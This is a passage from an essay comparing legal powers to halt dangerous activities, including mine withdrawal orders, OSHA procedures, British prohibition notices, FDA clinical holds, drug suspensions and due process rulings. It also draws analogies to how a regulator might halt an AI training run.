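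The Act also entitles miners idled by an order to their normal pay for the rest of the shift and for up to four hours of the next one, even if the operator later gets the order overturned. Miners therefore have less reason to resent an inspector or hide a hazard. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a listed company that receives an imminent danger order at a US mine must disclose it to investors within four business days.

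### Other US workplaces: the inspector has to ask

Most other American workplaces come under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. Section 13 of the Act, available as OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, describes an imminent danger in almost the same words as the Mine Act, but it allows only a federal district court to order the work to stop.

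An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger must tell the workers and the employer about the danger and that he or she is recommending court action. In practice the inspector also posts a notice at the site, but this is a warning that the employer can legally ignore. The agency's 1979 manual, quoted in *The Right of an Employee under OSHA to Refuse to Work* (Fluegel, 1979), stated that inspectors had no authority to close an operation or direct workers to leave. They could only ask the employer to remove the workers.

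If the employer refuses, the Secretary of Labor can petition the court. A judge can issue an order without notifying the employer, but that order lasts no more than five days. The judge can ban people from the dangerous area, except those who are making it safe. The ban also exempts people needed to keep a continuous process able to restart without a complete shutdown, such as workers who keep a furnace hot. The AI equivalent of those workers might be engineers who save a checkpoint and maintain the machines that hold it.

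Unusually, Section 13 also protects workers against a missed stop, which is a failure to halt an activity that then causes serious harm. If the Secretary "arbitrarily or capriciously" fails to go to court, workers who might get hurt can sue to force the Secretary to do so. This protection is weak when the danger is minutes away. Fluegel cites a lawyer who doubted its value in a 1974 article, partly because of delays in getting a hearing.

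### Why Congress withheld the power

Congress came close to giving OSHA inspectors the same kind of power as mine inspectors. One proposal would have let them shut down a plant for up to 72 hours if they found an imminent danger, according to Fluegel. The main House and Senate bills both included a shutdown power, according to the Supreme Court's account in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). The House sponsor, Dominick Daniels, dropped the power after it met opposition, and the House then passed a rival bill without it. The Senate kept the power, but the committee that reconciled the two versions removed it.

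The Court identified two objections. Opponents did not want federal officials to be able to drastically damage a business without a judge's involvement. They also worried that the power would draw the government into labour disputes. A union in a pay dispute might report a danger in the hope that an inspector would close the plant, and whatever the inspector did would help one side.

Businesses already distrusted the Labor Department. MacLaury writes that in December 1960 it had issued mandatory safety rules for federal contractors without hearings or prior announcement. It finally held hearings in 1964, which lasted two weeks and drew more than 100 witnesses, most from industry. In 1968 the US Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to a bill that would have given the Secretary of Labor broad powers over safety. The proposed shutdown power came before Congress soon afterward.

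Yet the same Congress had given coal mine inspectors the power to order workers out of a mine. President Nixon signed the coal law on December 30, 1969, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act on December 29, 1970. The objections about judges and labour disputes applied at least as strongly to coal, which had a powerful union and a long history of strikes. But coal had recently had a disaster, the 1968 explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, which MacLaury credits with spurring Congress to act. Its inspectors also worked in a single industry and had been issuing withdrawal orders for 17 years, while OSHA was to send new inspectors into every kind of business.

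The decision therefore seems to have depended more on how much legislators feared the hazard and trusted the inspectors than on a general principle about hearings. Unless a disaster came first, an AI regulator would start out more like OSHA in 1970, with new staff and an industry that doubts their competence.

The 1970 Act did not let inspectors order workers out, and it also gave workers no right to leave on their own. MacLaury notes that the First Congress had tried to give sailors a similar right in 1790. A crew could order its ship into the nearest port if the first mate and most of the seamen believed it was unseaworthy, but the law proved ineffective. The Labor Department created a narrow right for workers by regulation. It protects a worker who refuses, in good faith, to face what a reasonable person would consider a real danger of death or serious injury. There must be too little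 time to use the normal procedures and, where possible, the worker must first have asked the employer to fix the problem.

Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the department could do this. The Fifth Circuit held that it could not, because the rule gave workers a power that Congress had deliberately kept from inspectors. In the *Whirlpool* case, two maintenance men in Ohio had refused to walk on a wire screen high above a factory floor. A colleague had fallen through the screen to his death less than two weeks earlier. Whirlpool sent the men home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation but said that employers do not have to pay workers for the time they refuse to work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981).

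The Court rejected the claim that workers now had the power that inspectors lacked. Workers who walk away protect only themselves. They cannot send anyone else home or order the employer to fix the screen, and they risk their jobs if a court later finds they acted unreasonably.

### States that let inspectors stop work

More than 20 states do their own enforcement of workplace safety law for private employers under OSHA-approved plans, and some have given their inspectors the power to stop work that Congress withheld from OSHA's. Section 6325 of California's Labor Code requires the state safety agency to prohibit the use of any workplace or machine it considers an imminent hazard to employees, and to attach a conspicuous notice to it. Only the agency's staff may remove the notice, and only when the hazard is gone. Washington and Oregon have similar powers.

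California's law partly addresses the objection that Congress heard in 1970. The ban may cover only the immediate area of the hazard, so an inspector can take a dangerous saw out of use but cannot close the whole factory because of it. This limits the damage a mistaken order can do without making the inspector wait for a judge.

### One trench, three systems

Suppose four workers are laying pipe in a trench three metres deep with vertical, unsupported clay walls. A cubic metre of soil can weigh more than a car, so a collapse could kill all four within minutes. An inspector arrives at 9:00 a.m., but the employer wants to keep working. Steel supports can reach the site by 1:00 p.m. The times in the table are illustrative, but the steps follow the law in each system.

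| Time | British building site | US quarry (MSHA) | US building site (federal OSHA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 a.m. | The inspector sees the crew in the trench. | The inspector sees the crew in the trench. | The inspector sees the crew, unless the employer has demanded a warrant first. |
| 9:10 a.m. | The inspector tells the site manager that work in the trench must stop. | The inspector orders everyone out and decides how large an area to close. | The inspector warns the crew and asks the employer to take them out. The employer refuses. |
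| 9:30 a.m. | The inspector serves a prohibition notice with immediate effect. | The inspector puts the order in writing. | The inspector posts a notice of the danger and telephones the area director. |
| 11:00 a.m. | Work continues on the rest of the site. | Work continues in the rest of the quarry. | Government lawyers prepare a petition. The crew may still be in the trench. |
| 1:00 p.m. | The contractor installs the supports. | The operator installs the supports. | The lawyers file the petition in federal court. |
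| 3:00 p.m. | The crew goes back in. The contractor is responsible if the supports are inadequate. | The crew goes back in after an inspector has checked the trench and ended the order. | A judge may order the crew out. |

The right-hand column is optimistic about timing. Section 13 sets no deadline for the Secretary to file a petition or for the judge to decide on it. Under OSHA's 1979 manual, the agency's lawyers had to make immediate arrangements and inspectors had to give the case "absolute first priority", but someone still has to write down the evidence and find a judge. The Supreme Court also held in 1978 that an employer can insist that an OSHA inspector get a warrant before coming in, which could take all morning.

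Most cases probably never get that far. Fluegel suggests that few employers would order people back to work once an inspector had found an imminent danger. Doing so would create the best possible evidence for a later lawsuit. OSHA's system therefore works reasonably well with employers who listen, but it is slowest with the few who do not, for whom a binding order matters most. In California, the inspector could close the trench by about 9:30, as in Britain.

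Suppose the inspector sees plans for a trench with no supports before anyone has started digging. The British inspector can prohibit the work immediately, because the crew is likely to carry it out. The American definitions of imminent danger require an existing condition or practice, and a drawing is hard to describe as either, so the quarry inspector would probably have to wait until the digging began. Mine law addresses some future hazards by requiring operators of underground coal mines to get MSHA's approval for their roof support and ventilation plans.

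A planned training run is like the trench that has not yet been dug. If an AI law borrowed the American test of imminent danger, a regulator would have little to act on until the run was under way, or perhaps until the model had done something alarming. The British test would cover a planned run, but the case for stopping it would depend on the inspector's opinion about a risk that nobody could go and look at. An inspector judging a planned trench can at least base that opinion on how unsupported clay behaves.

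## How much evidence it takes to impose a stop and to lift one

Every stop power has an evidentiary threshold, which is how strong the evidence of danger must be before an authority may act. The wording is usually vague: the FDA looks for a "significant" risk, a British inspector for a risk of "serious" injury, and an American mine inspector for an "imminent" danger. These adjectives describe different things, so a test that sounds strict may be easy to meet.

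### Likelihood, gravity, timing and certainty

A law can set a minimum for how likely, how grave and how soon the harm must be, and for how sure the official must be. A worn lift cable may be unlikely to snap this month, but it could kill everyone in the lift if it does. A wet floor will probably make someone slip today, but the likely result is a bruise. An inspector who could act only against likely harm could close off the floor but could not stop the lift.

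People often confuse how likely a harm is with how certain the estimate is, because they express both as odds. Decades of accident records at a factory may show that one type of press injures about one operator in a thousand each year, which is a low likelihood and a reliable estimate. Before anyone has taken a new drug, reviewers might put the chance of serious harm anywhere between one in ten and one in ten thousand. More animal tests could narrow that range without making the drug safer.

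In *Secretary of Labor v. Jim Walter Resources, Inc*, a 2015 ruling by the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, the tribunal that hears American mine cases, the government had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that the inspector reasonably concluded that an imminent danger existed. It did not have to put a percentage on the chance of an accident.

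### The legal tests compared

The FDA's main ground for a clinical hold is an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". This standard sets no minimum probability or time limit, and the harm does not have to be fatal. The FDA does not need proof either. For holds over researcher misconduct, its guidance refers to "credible evidence" of serious violations.

When the FDA puts a drug study on hold for insufficient information, it does not have to show that harm is likely, serious or imminent. *Clinical Hold Decision*, a page from an old handbook of the FDA's drug centre, describes a hold as being for cases where the centre "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study avoids unreasonable risk.

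The FDA sets itself a higher standard for stopping a trial over its scientific design, when the likely result of letting it run is wasted effort, than for stopping one that is likely to injure people. In the 1980s, some drug companies and others argued that it should not stop trials for poor design at all. The agency replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, its 1987 explanation of the hold rules, that the words "clearly deficient" deliberately placed "a substantial burden" on the FDA to show that a flaw was critical. It left design out of the grounds for holding phase 1 trials because it did not want to impede innovation, and it accepted that a few poorly designed early trials would go ahead.

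A British inspector can be right to serve a prohibition notice even if the danger turns out not to exist. In April 2013, inspectors visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea and decided that the stairs and gratings leading to its helicopter deck were so corroded that someone might fall through. Chevron later had the metal tested, and all of it passed the British strength standard except a panel that an inspector had damaged by testing it with a fire axe. In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), the UK Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of the notice but accepted that the inspector had been fully justified in serving it.

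An inspector's opinion must still be reasonable. According to HSE, missing precautions can support it. If a job normally requires qualified staff and there are none, the inspector may conclude that there is a risk of serious injury, provided that nothing else reduces the risk. The inspector does not need accident statistics. A regulator could similarly judge a planned AI training run by whether the developer had taken the precautions that others in the field take, but only once the field had agreed on them.

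The British test can also be met when the activity is not under way. In 2001, a court held that an inspector could serve a prohibition notice after a major rail accident, even though the operator had already suspended trains along the affected route and was unlikely to restart them soon. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator make a developer's voluntary pause binding by serving an order.

American mine law is stricter about likelihood. In *Old Ben Coal Corporation v. Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals* (1975), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed three withdrawal orders over loose coal and coal dust, which in places lay more than a foot deep. The court applied a test from an earlier case. A danger is imminent if a reasonable person with an inspector's training would think that, if normal mining continued, an accident was "at least just as probable as not" before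 anyone could remove the hazard.

Taken literally, the court's formula requires a probability of at least 50%, but in practice the court required much less. The company argued that there was no appreciable methane and nothing to ignite the dust. The judges upheld all three orders, though nobody calculated whether a fire was as likely as not. They reasoned that an inspector should not have to wait until a conveyor's rollers rubbed against the coal hard enough to make a spark.

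A danger is imminent if it could cause harm before anyone fixes it, so a crack that will bring down a roof in three weeks may be imminent if the repair takes a month. The court also rejected the idea that "imminent" means "immediate". If inspectors had to wait until an explosion was seconds away, it would probably happen while the miners were leaving. The law also lets some people stay behind to make repairs, which would make little sense if orders applied only when the mine was about to explode.

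In the Jim Walter case, an inspector at an Alabama coal mine in August 2012 measured more than 5% methane in a small roof cavity, enough to explode. He ordered the miners out. They cleared the gas in less than 20 minutes by extending a ventilation curtain about 25 feet. The only plausible source of a spark was an out-of-service supply vehicle parked at least 200 feet away.

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission upheld the order by three votes to two. Two commissioners in the majority thought that explosive gas where miners work or travel was enough by itself to justify the order. The third relied on the possibility that someone would drive the vehicle underneath. The dissenters listed seven things that would have had to happen before the gas was gone, from someone putting the vehicle back in service to a spark flying several feet up into the cavity, and called the combination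 "wholly improbable". The commissioners disagreed despite having the same facts and statute, so an AI law that relied on the phrase "imminent danger" would not by itself settle much about when a stop is justified.

The table sets out the main tests. The last row covers approved drugs.

| Test | How likely | How grave | How soon | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable and significant risk (clinical hold) | No minimum; depends on the disease and the trial | Illness or injury | No limit | The FDA must make a finding |
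| Insufficient information (clinical hold) | No minimum | No minimum | No limit | The FDA cannot assess the risk |
| Risk of serious personal injury (British notice) | No minimum | Serious injury or disease | No limit | One inspector's reasonable opinion |
| Imminent danger (US mines) | Reasonable expectation; even odds in some cases | Death or serious physical harm | Before anyone can fix it | An inspector's reasonable conclusion |
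| Imminent hazard (approved drugs) | Substantial likelihood | Serious harm | Before the ordinary process ends | The health secretary's judgment, with a rational basis |

### Phenformin and the meaning of "imminent hazard"

Once the FDA has approved a drug, withdrawing it normally requires notice and a hearing, which can take many months. The exception is when the drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public health". Only the cabinet secretary responsible for health can invoke this exception, and the secretary cannot delegate the decision. Secretary Joseph Califano was the first to use the power, in July 1977.

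Phenformin was a pill that lowered blood sugar in adults with diabetes who did not depend on insulin. It could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee voted unanimously for the drug's removal from the market. In April 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organization, petitioned the FDA to suspend it immediately. The FDA began the ordinary withdrawal process on May 6 and held a public hearing on the petition a week later.

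FDA staff estimated that phenformin killed between 0.125 and 2 of every 1,000 users each year, or between 4 and 60 people a month, which implies that 360,000 to 385,000 people were taking it. In his order, Califano estimated that 10 to 700 people would likely die during the 6 to 12 more months the ordinary process might take. The lower figure looks too small, since 4 deaths a month for 6 months is 24. He suspended the drug's approval and gave doctors and patients 90 days before general sales had to end.

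Seven doctors and six patients sued. They argued that Congress had meant the power for emergencies, and that this could not be one because much of the evidence was old and officials had taken months to act. The District Court, District of Columbia, in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), refused to block the suspension. It accepted the five factors that Califano had weighed:

- how severe the harm could be while the ordinary process ran its course
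- how likely the drug was to cause that harm in that time
- the risk to current patients of losing the drug, given the other treatments available
- how likely the ordinary process was to end in withdrawal anyway
- whether there were other ways to protect the public

The judge rejected what he called the plaintiffs' "crisis" interpretation and, borrowing from pesticide cases, held that a hazard is imminent if serious harm is substantially likely during "any realistic projection of the administrative process". As in the mines, whether a hazard is imminent depends on how long the alternative would take. The FDA's definition, in eCFR's *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions*, similarly covers a threat that should not continue while a hearing takes place, and officials can declare the hazard before anyone has suffered the final injury.

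The age of the evidence also did not matter, because the FDA said it had recognized the size of the risk only when it re-examined the data after the May hearing. Disagreement among respectable scientists did not matter either. A court reviewing the secretary's decision had to decide only whether the facts and the choice were rationally connected.

The 90-day delay is harder to reconcile with an emergency. If people had kept taking phenformin at the same rate, the FDA's estimates would imply another 12 to 180 deaths in that time. But stopping overnight would have left hundreds of thousands of people with diabetes without their usual treatment, and the judge found a gradual withdrawal reasonable.

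In this preliminary ruling, the judge assumed, without deciding, that the death estimates were valid. He noted that the suspension might prove arbitrary if the plaintiffs later showed that the estimates had no foundation, and he refused the government's request to end the case without a trial. *Forsham* therefore shows how little an official has to prove to keep a stop in force while the case continues.

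### When a stop is worth its cost

Califano's factors can almost be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the activity causes harm if it continues, *H* the size of that harm, *a* the share of the harm that a stop would prevent, and *C* the loss the delay would cause.

If the activity continues, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. If the authority stops it, some harm may still occur, and the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *a*) × *H* + *C*. Stopping is better when the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to:

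*p* × *H* × *a* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *a* × *H* gives the probability above which a stop is worthwhile:

*p* = *C* / (*aH*)

Harm and delay must be measured in the same units to be compared. When US agencies assess safety rules, they value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, so $10 million is used here as a round figure. The other numbers in the following examples are invented.

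Suppose ten patients are about to receive a new drug in a trial, and a bad reaction in an earlier patient has raised doubts about its safety. If the drug is as toxic as it now looks, it will kill two of them, so *H* is $20 million. A hold would avert 90% of that harm and cost $900,000 in delay. The threshold is 0.9 / (0.9 × 20), or 5%, so the FDA should impose the hold if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the drug caused the reaction.

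If the patients are dying of something else and the drug may be their best hope, the delay costs much more. If it costs $9 million, the threshold rises to 50%. This is why the FDA considers the disease when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable.

Suppose a factory press has no guard, and a serious hand injury would cost $1 million. Under an improvement notice, the press could keep running for 21 days. A prohibition notice would stop it for two days while someone fitted a guard, costing $4,000 in lost output, and would prevent all the harm. The threshold is therefore a 4,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.4%, chance of injury over those 21 days. If presses like this injure someone about once every five years, the chance over 21 days is about 1.2%, and the inspector should stop the press. If they injure someone once every 20 years, the chance is about 0.3%, and the improvement notice is enough.

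The same arithmetic supports the majority in the Jim Walter case. The inspector counted eight other miners in the area. If an explosion would have killed all eight, and clearing the area cost $10,000, the order was worthwhile if the chance of an explosion was greater than 1 in 8,000. The dissenters may well have been right that an explosion was improbable, but such a short stop could be justified anyway. A threshold of 50% would make sense only if the stoppage cost half as much as the disaster.

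A regulator that follows this rule will often stop activities that were safe enough to continue. At a threshold of 5%, up to 19 out of 20 stops could be mistaken in this way. The stop involving Chevron's staircase was one of these mistakes. A high rate of mistaken stops does not by itself show that a regulator is too cautious, but it does make it important to keep each stop short and limit the losses it causes.

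The share averted, *a*, should count only what a stop achieves beyond the next best measure. The phenformin plaintiffs argued that better warning labels might have reduced the danger. If they were right, a suspension would have averted less additional harm and the threshold would have been higher. Califano answered that labels would not reduce the drug's use quickly enough. Similarly, *a* falls if someone else would cause the same harm anyway, as a rival AI developer might.

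The threshold for imposing a stop is hardest to set when nobody knows how large the harm could be. Suppose a stop would cost $100 million and avert half the harm, but estimates of that harm range from $1 billion to $1 trillion. The threshold then depends almost entirely on how much weight the decision-maker gives the highest estimate.

| Belief about the size of the harm | Probability needed to justify a stop |
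|---|---|
| Certainly $1 billion | 20% |
| 99% chance of $1 billion, 1% chance of $1 trillion | About 1.8% |
| Equal chances of $1 billion and $1 trillion | About 0.04% |
| Certainly $1 trillion | 0.02% |

Moving from the first row to the second cuts the threshold by a factor of 11, even though the decision-maker still thinks the worst case is very unlikely. This makes the rule easy to abuse, because anyone who wants a stop can justify it by describing a big enough disaster. Refusing to count the worst case would be just as arbitrary. With phenformin, estimates of deaths varied by a factor of 70, but even the lowest was ten, so the uncertainty mattered less.

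Existing laws mostly avoid the problem by setting in advance how serious the possible harm must be. A British inspector has to find a risk of serious injury but does not have to estimate how many people it might affect. This keeps speculation out of the decision, but it also makes the legal test the same for a machine that could crush one hand as for a plant that could poison a town.

Making the stop cheaper would also limit the problem. If the authority in the example could halt the activity briefly for $5 million and still avert half the harm, the threshold would be 1% even on the lowest estimate. A law could therefore allow a short stop on weak evidence and require stronger evidence to extend it. The FDA's powers roughly follow this pattern, since it needs much less evidence to put a trial on hold than to terminate an application immediately.

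### Stopping rules that trials set in advance

Sponsors, as well as regulators, can stop drug trials. Many large trials have a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians, who review the results while the trial is still running and advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop it. The sponsor and the trial's doctors usually do not see those results, so that they cannot influence the outcome. The committee has no legal power, but it has better information than a regulator would normally have.

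Committees usually agree before the trial starts on how strong the results must be to justify stopping. They do this partly to prevent argument over what counts as convincing after everyone has seen the numbers, and partly because repeated checks produce false alarms.

Statisticians measure the difference between two groups of patients with a z-score, which is the size of the difference divided by its typical random variation. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the end of a trial will give a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time. If the committee checks five times at equal intervals and stops whenever the score crosses that line, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. With ten checks it is about 19%. Every check gives chance another opportunity to produce an extreme result. (Five independent tests would give 23%, but each check includes the data from earlier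 ones, so the results tend to move together.)

In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a solution that is still widely used. They set a very high boundary at the first check and lowered it at each later one. For five equally spaced checks and an overall false alarm rate of 5%, the boundary at check *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

| Check | Share of data collected | z-score needed to stop | Chance of so extreme a score at that check if the drug has no effect |
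|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The early boundaries are high because results from only a few patients can easily be misleading. The last boundary is close to the usual 1.96, so the trial loses little by allowing the earlier checks.

These boundaries make sense for deciding that a drug works, but they can be too strict for deciding that it does harm. Imagine a trial with 1,000 patients, half of them on a placebo. At the first check, 100 patients in each group have finished treatment, and 13 have died on the drug against 3 on the placebo. The z-score is about 2.6, far short of the O'Brien–Fleming boundary of 4.56. With 3 deaths on the placebo, it would take 26 deaths on the drug to cross that boundary.

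Few committees would wait that long. A common alternative is the boundary that the British statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977, which stays the same at every check and is 2.41 when there are five checks. A committee that uses this boundary for harm will recommend stopping at 13 deaths.

The usual argument for treating harm differently is that it takes less evidence to abandon a drug than to recommend it. Evidence for changing how doctors treat patients has to convince people who were not involved in the trial, whereas only the sponsor has to be convinced to drop a drug that nobody yet prescribes. Each further death would only confirm what the committee already suspects.

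This argument is weaker when doctors already use a treatment widely, because weak evidence of harm may not persuade them to stop prescribing it. The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial of combined hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women, still required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, allowing a false alarm rate of 5% for harm and 2.5% for benefit. Its monitoring committee recommended stopping in May 2002, after an average of about five years, when the evidence on breast cancer had crossed the threshold for harm and the overall risks appeared to exceed the benefits.

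A looser boundary will sometimes end the trial of a drug that would have saved lives. A boundary is also useless if researchers ignore it, as they did in Jesse Gelsinger's trial.

Developers who test AI models at successive checkpoints face the same problem of repeated looks. If a test for a dangerous ability has a 5% false alarm rate and the developer runs it on 20 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% if the results are independent, and could be much lower if they are correlated. An authority that wanted to stop training after one bad result would need to know how many tests the developer had run. It could also require the developer to state, before training began, which results would lead to a halt.

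Mine law contains a stopping rule of this kind. According to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, a coal mine must test for methane at each working place at the start of a shift and every 20 minutes during it. If methane reaches 1.5%, everyone except those fixing the problem must leave, and the mine must cut power to the area. Methane explodes only between 5% and 15%, but Congress set the limit lower because the gas can build up quickly beyond 1.5%. Nobody has to decide whether an explosion is likely, because Congress already made that judgment when it set the limit.

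### What it takes to lift a stop

Miners must leave when the methane reading reaches 1.5% and may return once it falls below 1.0%. The gap is there because, with a single limit, a crew might have to go in and out all day as the reading drifted above and below it.

Most stop powers have a similar gap, though few have numerical thresholds. The authority needs some evidence of danger to impose a stop, but the stopped party usually has to show that the danger has gone before the stop is lifted. If the evidence is inconclusive, a running activity continues and a stopped one stays stopped, even if the two are equally risky.

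The evidence a stopped party needs to lift an order depends on the kind of order. To end a clinical hold, a sponsor must correct the deficiencies the FDA identified or "otherwise" satisfy the agency that the trial can proceed, according to the eCFR. The second option covers a sponsor that cannot fix a fault but can show that it does not matter. When the FDA has terminated an application immediately because of danger, the standard is higher, because new submissions must "eliminate such danger".

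An employer under a prohibition notice has to remedy only the matters the notice lists, but *30 USC 817* requires a mine operator under an imminent danger order to remove both the danger and its cause. Blowing methane out of a cavity would remove the danger, but if a ventilation fault had let the gas collect there, the inspector could keep the area closed until someone repaired the fault.

There are good reasons to place the burden on the stopped party. It can usually fix the problem, and it has the records and a strong incentive to produce evidence quickly. The Seventh Circuit reasoned similarly in *Old Ben* about a hearing on whether an order had been valid. It held that the government must first present enough evidence to support the order and that the operator must then prove it wrong, partly because a mine's owner knows its condition best.

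Judge Wilbur Pell disagreed. He accepted that an inspector should be able to close a mine without convincing anyone else, but he thought the government should have to prove the inspector had been right once the emergency was over. The dispute was about conditions in one place at one moment, which the inspector knew at least as well as the company did. Pell's position has largely prevailed, since the government bore the burden of proof in the Jim Walter case 40 years later. Under either approach, the operator must still fix the hazard before miners go back in.

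The decision rule supports Pell's concern that burdens matter. The threshold for keeping a stop in place should be about the same as for imposing it, unless the consequences of stopping or continuing have changed. If the FDA would let a trial start with a 3% risk, it needs a reason to keep the same trial on hold at 3%. One good reason is that the event that led to the hold has cast doubt on the sponsor's other claims. The existing hold is not itself a reason, and the losses from delay keep growing.

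A stop with no stated condition for lifting it makes this worse. HSE addresses the problem in its slower orders, called improvement notices. It says these notices cannot require anything that can't be completed within the time allowed. An inspector can require an employer to fit a guard by a certain date, but not to keep the guard in good condition, since the employer could never finish doing that. The inspector can, however, require a maintenance system by that date.

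Even a clear condition for restarting work can be based on a mistake, and the employer may still have to meet it. A British inspector cannot withdraw a prohibition notice that has taken immediate effect, even after accepting that the danger never existed. The UK Supreme Court observed in Chevron's case that, without an effective appeal, an employer might have to make repairs everyone knew were unnecessary before restarting work, which for Chevron could have meant replacing sound stairs.

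A hold that neither side resolves can also turn into a closure. When the FDA wrote its hold rules in 1987, some commenters wanted it to declare an application inactive only if the sponsor had stopped contesting the hold. The agency refused, saying it needed to "clear the books". The FDA said an unresolved dispute may be a good reason to keep an application active, but the decision remains with the agency that imposed the hold.

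An order to halt AI training "until the model is safe" would have the same defect, because no developer could prove that a model will never do anything dangerous. An order could instead require the developer to close a specified security hole, or to have outside testers repeat a named test and get a result below a stated limit. The developer would then know what to do, and a court could tell whether the developer had complied.

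## Hearings and appeals

In the United States, ordering someone to stop an activity before hearing from them raises a constitutional question. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to states and cities. Property here includes a licence, a job or the running of a business. Due process normally requires a hearing before the government acts, but the Supreme Court has allowed the hearing to come afterwards in cases about spoiled poultry, vitamin pills, a racehorse, surface mines and a bank president. Courts would probably turn to these cases if a developer challenged an American order to halt AI training.

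### When the hearing can come afterwards

On October 2, 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage warehouse, saying the meat had gone bad. A city ordinance required them to seize and destroy such food on the spot. The warehouse company refused. It said the poultry was sound and would keep for another three months, which left plenty of time for a hearing.

In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court ruled against the company. It held that the city could destroy unfit food without a hearing first, and that legislators could largely decide what counted as an emergency. Cold storage made no difference, because if the city had to wait, someone would have to guard the food to make sure nobody sold it, which would cost money and might not work. An AI developer that offered to leave a suspect model's weights untouched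 on a disk until a hearing would be making the company's argument, and could expect a similar reply.

The owner could sue afterwards. The officials who had destroyed the food would then have to prove to a jury that it had been unfit, and their opinion at the time would not bind anyone. The Court cited a Massachusetts case in which a horse's owner could sue the men who had killed it on a health board's orders, even though the board had decided that the horse had glanders, a contagious disease. This remedy protects owners, but it also gives inspectors a strong reason not to destroy poultry that may be unfit, because they may have to pay for a reasonable mistake.

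The Chicago inspectors had also refused to let the warehouse do any business until it gave up the barrels, although it held about $2 million worth of other goods. The Court called this "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", but did not rule on it because the company's lawyers had not pressed the point.

In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to seize products before a hearing even though nobody was in physical danger. The case concerned Nutrilite, a food supplement made from alfalfa, watercress, parsley and synthetic vitamins. Officials objected to its sales booklet. An early version said that Nutrilite had "cured or greatly helped" dozens of ailments, including deafness, ulcers and worry over small things. The law normally allowed only one seizure case at a time over the same label, but it allowed more if officials found probable cause to believe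 that the label was materially misleading. They made that finding without a hearing, and the government carried out eleven seizures between September and December 1948.

Each seizure began a court case in which the company could defend its product. The Court held that this was enough, because due process in a case about property requires only "at some stage an opportunity for a hearing and a judicial determination".

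Justice Robert Jackson dissented. The lower court had found that the government brought cases in widely separated parts of the country to harass the company, and intended the publicity to hurt its business before any trial. Jackson complained that the majority had ignored this finding. His objection is still a good one, because a later hearing can correct an honest mistake but may come too late to protect a company from an official who wants to damage it.

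The modern test for how much process is due comes from a case about welfare payments. Officials told a disabled worker named Eldridge that they thought he had recovered. They let him reply in writing, then stopped his benefits without an oral hearing. The US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) approved this procedure and set out three factors for courts to weigh:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
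- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguards

The first factor counted against Eldridge because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and he would receive back pay if he won. On the second, decisions about benefits were based mostly on medical findings, which doctors could report in writing. On the third, hearings for everyone who asked would have been expensive.

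The Court gave no formula, but the trade-off resembles the earlier one about when a stop is worth its cost. Let *r* be the amount by which a prior hearing would reduce the chance of a mistaken stop, *c* the daily cost of such a stop, and *T* the number of days before a later hearing would correct it. Let *q* be the chance that the activity causes harm while everyone waits for the prior hearing, and *H* the size of that harm. Leaving aside the cost of the hearing itself, the authority should hear the other side first if:

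*r* × *c* × *T* > *q* × *H*

A quick hearing after a stop order helps justify skipping one beforehand. Suppose, using invented figures, that halting a training run costs $2 million a day, that a prior hearing would cut the chance of a mistaken stop by 20 percentage points, and that waiting for it carries a 0.1% chance of $5 billion in harm. The expected harm from waiting is then $5 million. If a run would stay halted for 30 days until a later hearing, holding the hearing first would save an expected $12 million, and the authority should hear the developer before acting. If the later hearing would take only five days, the expected saving falls to $2 million, and the authority should stop the run first.

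The US Supreme Court treated a prompt hearing as a constitutional requirement in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). John Barchi trained a harness racing horse that tested positive for a drug after a race in New York in June 1976. Barchi said he knew nothing about the drug, and two lie detector tests supported him. But New York's rules let the state presume that the trainer had either drugged the horse or failed to guard it properly, unless he showed otherwise. The state suspended him for 15 days.

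The Court accepted that the state could suspend Barchi before a hearing, because the state's expert had reported a positive test and investigators had listened to Barchi's side informally. But New York law set no deadline for the hearing, gave the racing board up to 30 days afterwards to decide, and kept the suspension in force throughout. A trainer was as likely as not to serve the full 15 days before the state had to prove anything. The Court therefore held that Barchi's suspension was unconstitutional.

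The US Supreme Court case *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981) concerned a power much closer to a safety inspector's. A 1977 law on surface mining, separate from the Mine Act, requires the Secretary of the Interior to halt an operation immediately if an inspection finds a violation that puts the public in immediate danger or threatens serious environmental harm. Congress was thinking of disasters such as the 1972 flood at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, where a dam made of coal mine waste collapsed, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless.

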